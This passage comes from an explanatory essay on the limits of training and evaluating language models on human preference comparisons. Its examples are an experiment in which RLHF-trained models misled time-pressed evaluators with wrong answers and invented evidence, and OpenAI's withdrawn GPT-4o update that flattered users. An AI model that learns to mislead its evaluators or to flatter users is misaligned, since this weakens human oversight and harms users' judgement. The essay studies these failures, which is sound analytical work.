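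Laziness doesn't explain the results either. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The increase in errors was clear for both reading models (*p* = 0.003) but barely significant for programming (*p* = 0.049), which had only 10 evaluators. The main uncertainty is how far the results apply to larger models, easier questions or evaluators with more time. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the evaluators' ability.

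### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI saw a similar problem in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

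Before the launch, a small number of users tried the new model. OpenAI's tests of this kind measure ratings, usage and preferences between responses shown side by side, so they include something close to a win rate. The users seemed to like the model, and most of the company's other tests looked good. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release, and later described the launch as "the wrong call".

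This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because OpenAI published no figures from its user tests and had changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. Unlike the reading and programming tasks, this case also has no answer key. Users said they liked the responses, and OpenAI decided their short-term reactions were a poor guide.

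One could object that OpenAI overruled its users. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account from the week of the withdrawal, says in the company's defence that it hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That is plausible, since flattery that is pleasant once may be harmful as a habit. But this defence relies on a judgement that someone's later or more considered view should count for more than their first reaction.

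### Informed preferences

Someone who sees informed preferences as the best available evidence of values can accept all of these results. The tenant would choose differently if she knew the law didn't exist, and the evaluators would reject most of the wrong programs if they saw the full test results. On this view, the remedy is to ask people who have better information and more time. It also leaves the decision with the people concerned, which is a considerable advantage because they usually know more about their own lives than a developer does.

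The reading task already relies on a distinction between hasty and careful judgements. Its answer key comes from groups of three to five people who judged each question without a time limit, and almost everyone would trust their judgements over the hasty ones.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as only a partial solution, because preferences also change without becoming better informed. A person may take up a new way of life, lose an old interest, or get used to bad conditions and stop wanting anything better. Suppose a user dislikes flattery at first but comes to want it after a year with a flattering chatbot. The user could hold either preference even with full information, so a developer would still have to decide which one counts. Using the current preference would reward the chatbot for having changed it.

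### Values as reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty, health or beauty. A preference only ranks one option above another, so different values can produce the same preference. Two annotators might both prefer a short answer about a medical test, one because it is clearer and the other because it is less frightening. If the clearest answer to the next question is also the most frightening, they will disagree, and no one could have predicted this from their earlier choices alone.

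More comparisons could reveal this difference, so it isn't a decisive objection to learning from choices. But the number of possible situations is enormous, and a developer who knows the reasons behind the choices can predict them in situations that no dataset covers.

Some choices also lack an overall answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person deciding between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure country without political freedom. The person may find neither option better without regarding them as equally good, but a forced choice would still produce a winner.

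They add that annotators often aren't reporting personal preferences. When a developer asks which response is less harmful, the annotator applies a standard of harmfulness, and the label is evidence about that standard. Pooling such labels can miss some kinds of discrimination if most annotators are insensitive to them. Even sincere answers depend on the question asked. Most users might say that they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but also that it shouldn't reproduce them.

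Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers should train AI systems to meet the standards of a role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. They present this as a research agenda and don't claim to have a decisive argument for each part. They would still give comparisons a large role as information about what people care about, but they reject treating comparisons as the goal.

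### What the theorem says about values

Zhang and Ranganath don't have to take a side in this dispute. Their result concerns evaluations that use preference data "without additional assumptions", and they treat the preference probabilities as a property of the environment in which a developer collects labels. A panel with three minutes and a panel with no time limit are different environments, each with its own preference probabilities and its own win rates, which could rank two models in opposite orders. Both win rates satisfy the theorem's conditions, so the theorem gives no basis for trusting one panel over the other.

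It also can't count against a test of correctness, because such a test uses information from outside the comparisons. The section containing the theorem is titled "Win Rate is the Only Evaluation that can Matter", which suggests a much stronger claim than the proof supports.

### Principles, verification and deliberation

Developers already use sources of information besides comparisons. Each can correct errors in people's choices, but only under a further assumption.

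Written principles state which reasons should count in judging a response. OpenAI gave the InstructGPT annotators pages of guidance on ranking responses by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were. It now also publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. In a method called Constitutional AI, a language model criticises and revises its own responses according to written principles, then trains on the revisions. A principle against flattery can take priority over a user's enjoyment of it, and other people can read and dispute the principle.

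This assumes that the principles are good ones and that annotators or models apply them as intended. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company launched the flattering update, but the launch process included no test for it. Lambert points out that outsiders can't check whether commercial models reflect the instructions that annotators received. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that even strong language models have struggled to reproduce human judgements on subtle moral questions.

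Verified outcomes replace an evaluator's impression with a check, such as running a program. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, accuracy improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled people much less often. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the earlier problem, because the training method was otherwise the same.

This assumes that the check covers what matters. The programming model that misled evaluators had also trained on an automatic check, but that check had only two simple tests. A check can be exact and still leave out most of what people want. Lambert's example is a request to describe the ocean in lowercase letters. A program can confirm that the response has no capitals, but not that the description is good.

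Deliberation gives people time, information and other people's arguments before they decide. It can reveal that the law in the tenant example is fictional and bring out reasons that people miss when they choose quickly. It also helps with questions that no program can check, such as how an assistant should respond to an angry person who wants revenge. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and explore broader, democratic feedback on ChatGPT's default behaviour.

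Relying on deliberation assumes that it improves people's judgement and doesn't merely change it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices between gambles were rational, then argued for one of the answers. Some participants changed their minds, but that alone doesn't show that they had been wrong before. Even the order of questions can affect how people describe their values. Someone also has to choose the information and arguments that people hear. If a persuasive language model supplies them, it could include the same kind of invented evidence that misled the readers who had three minutes.
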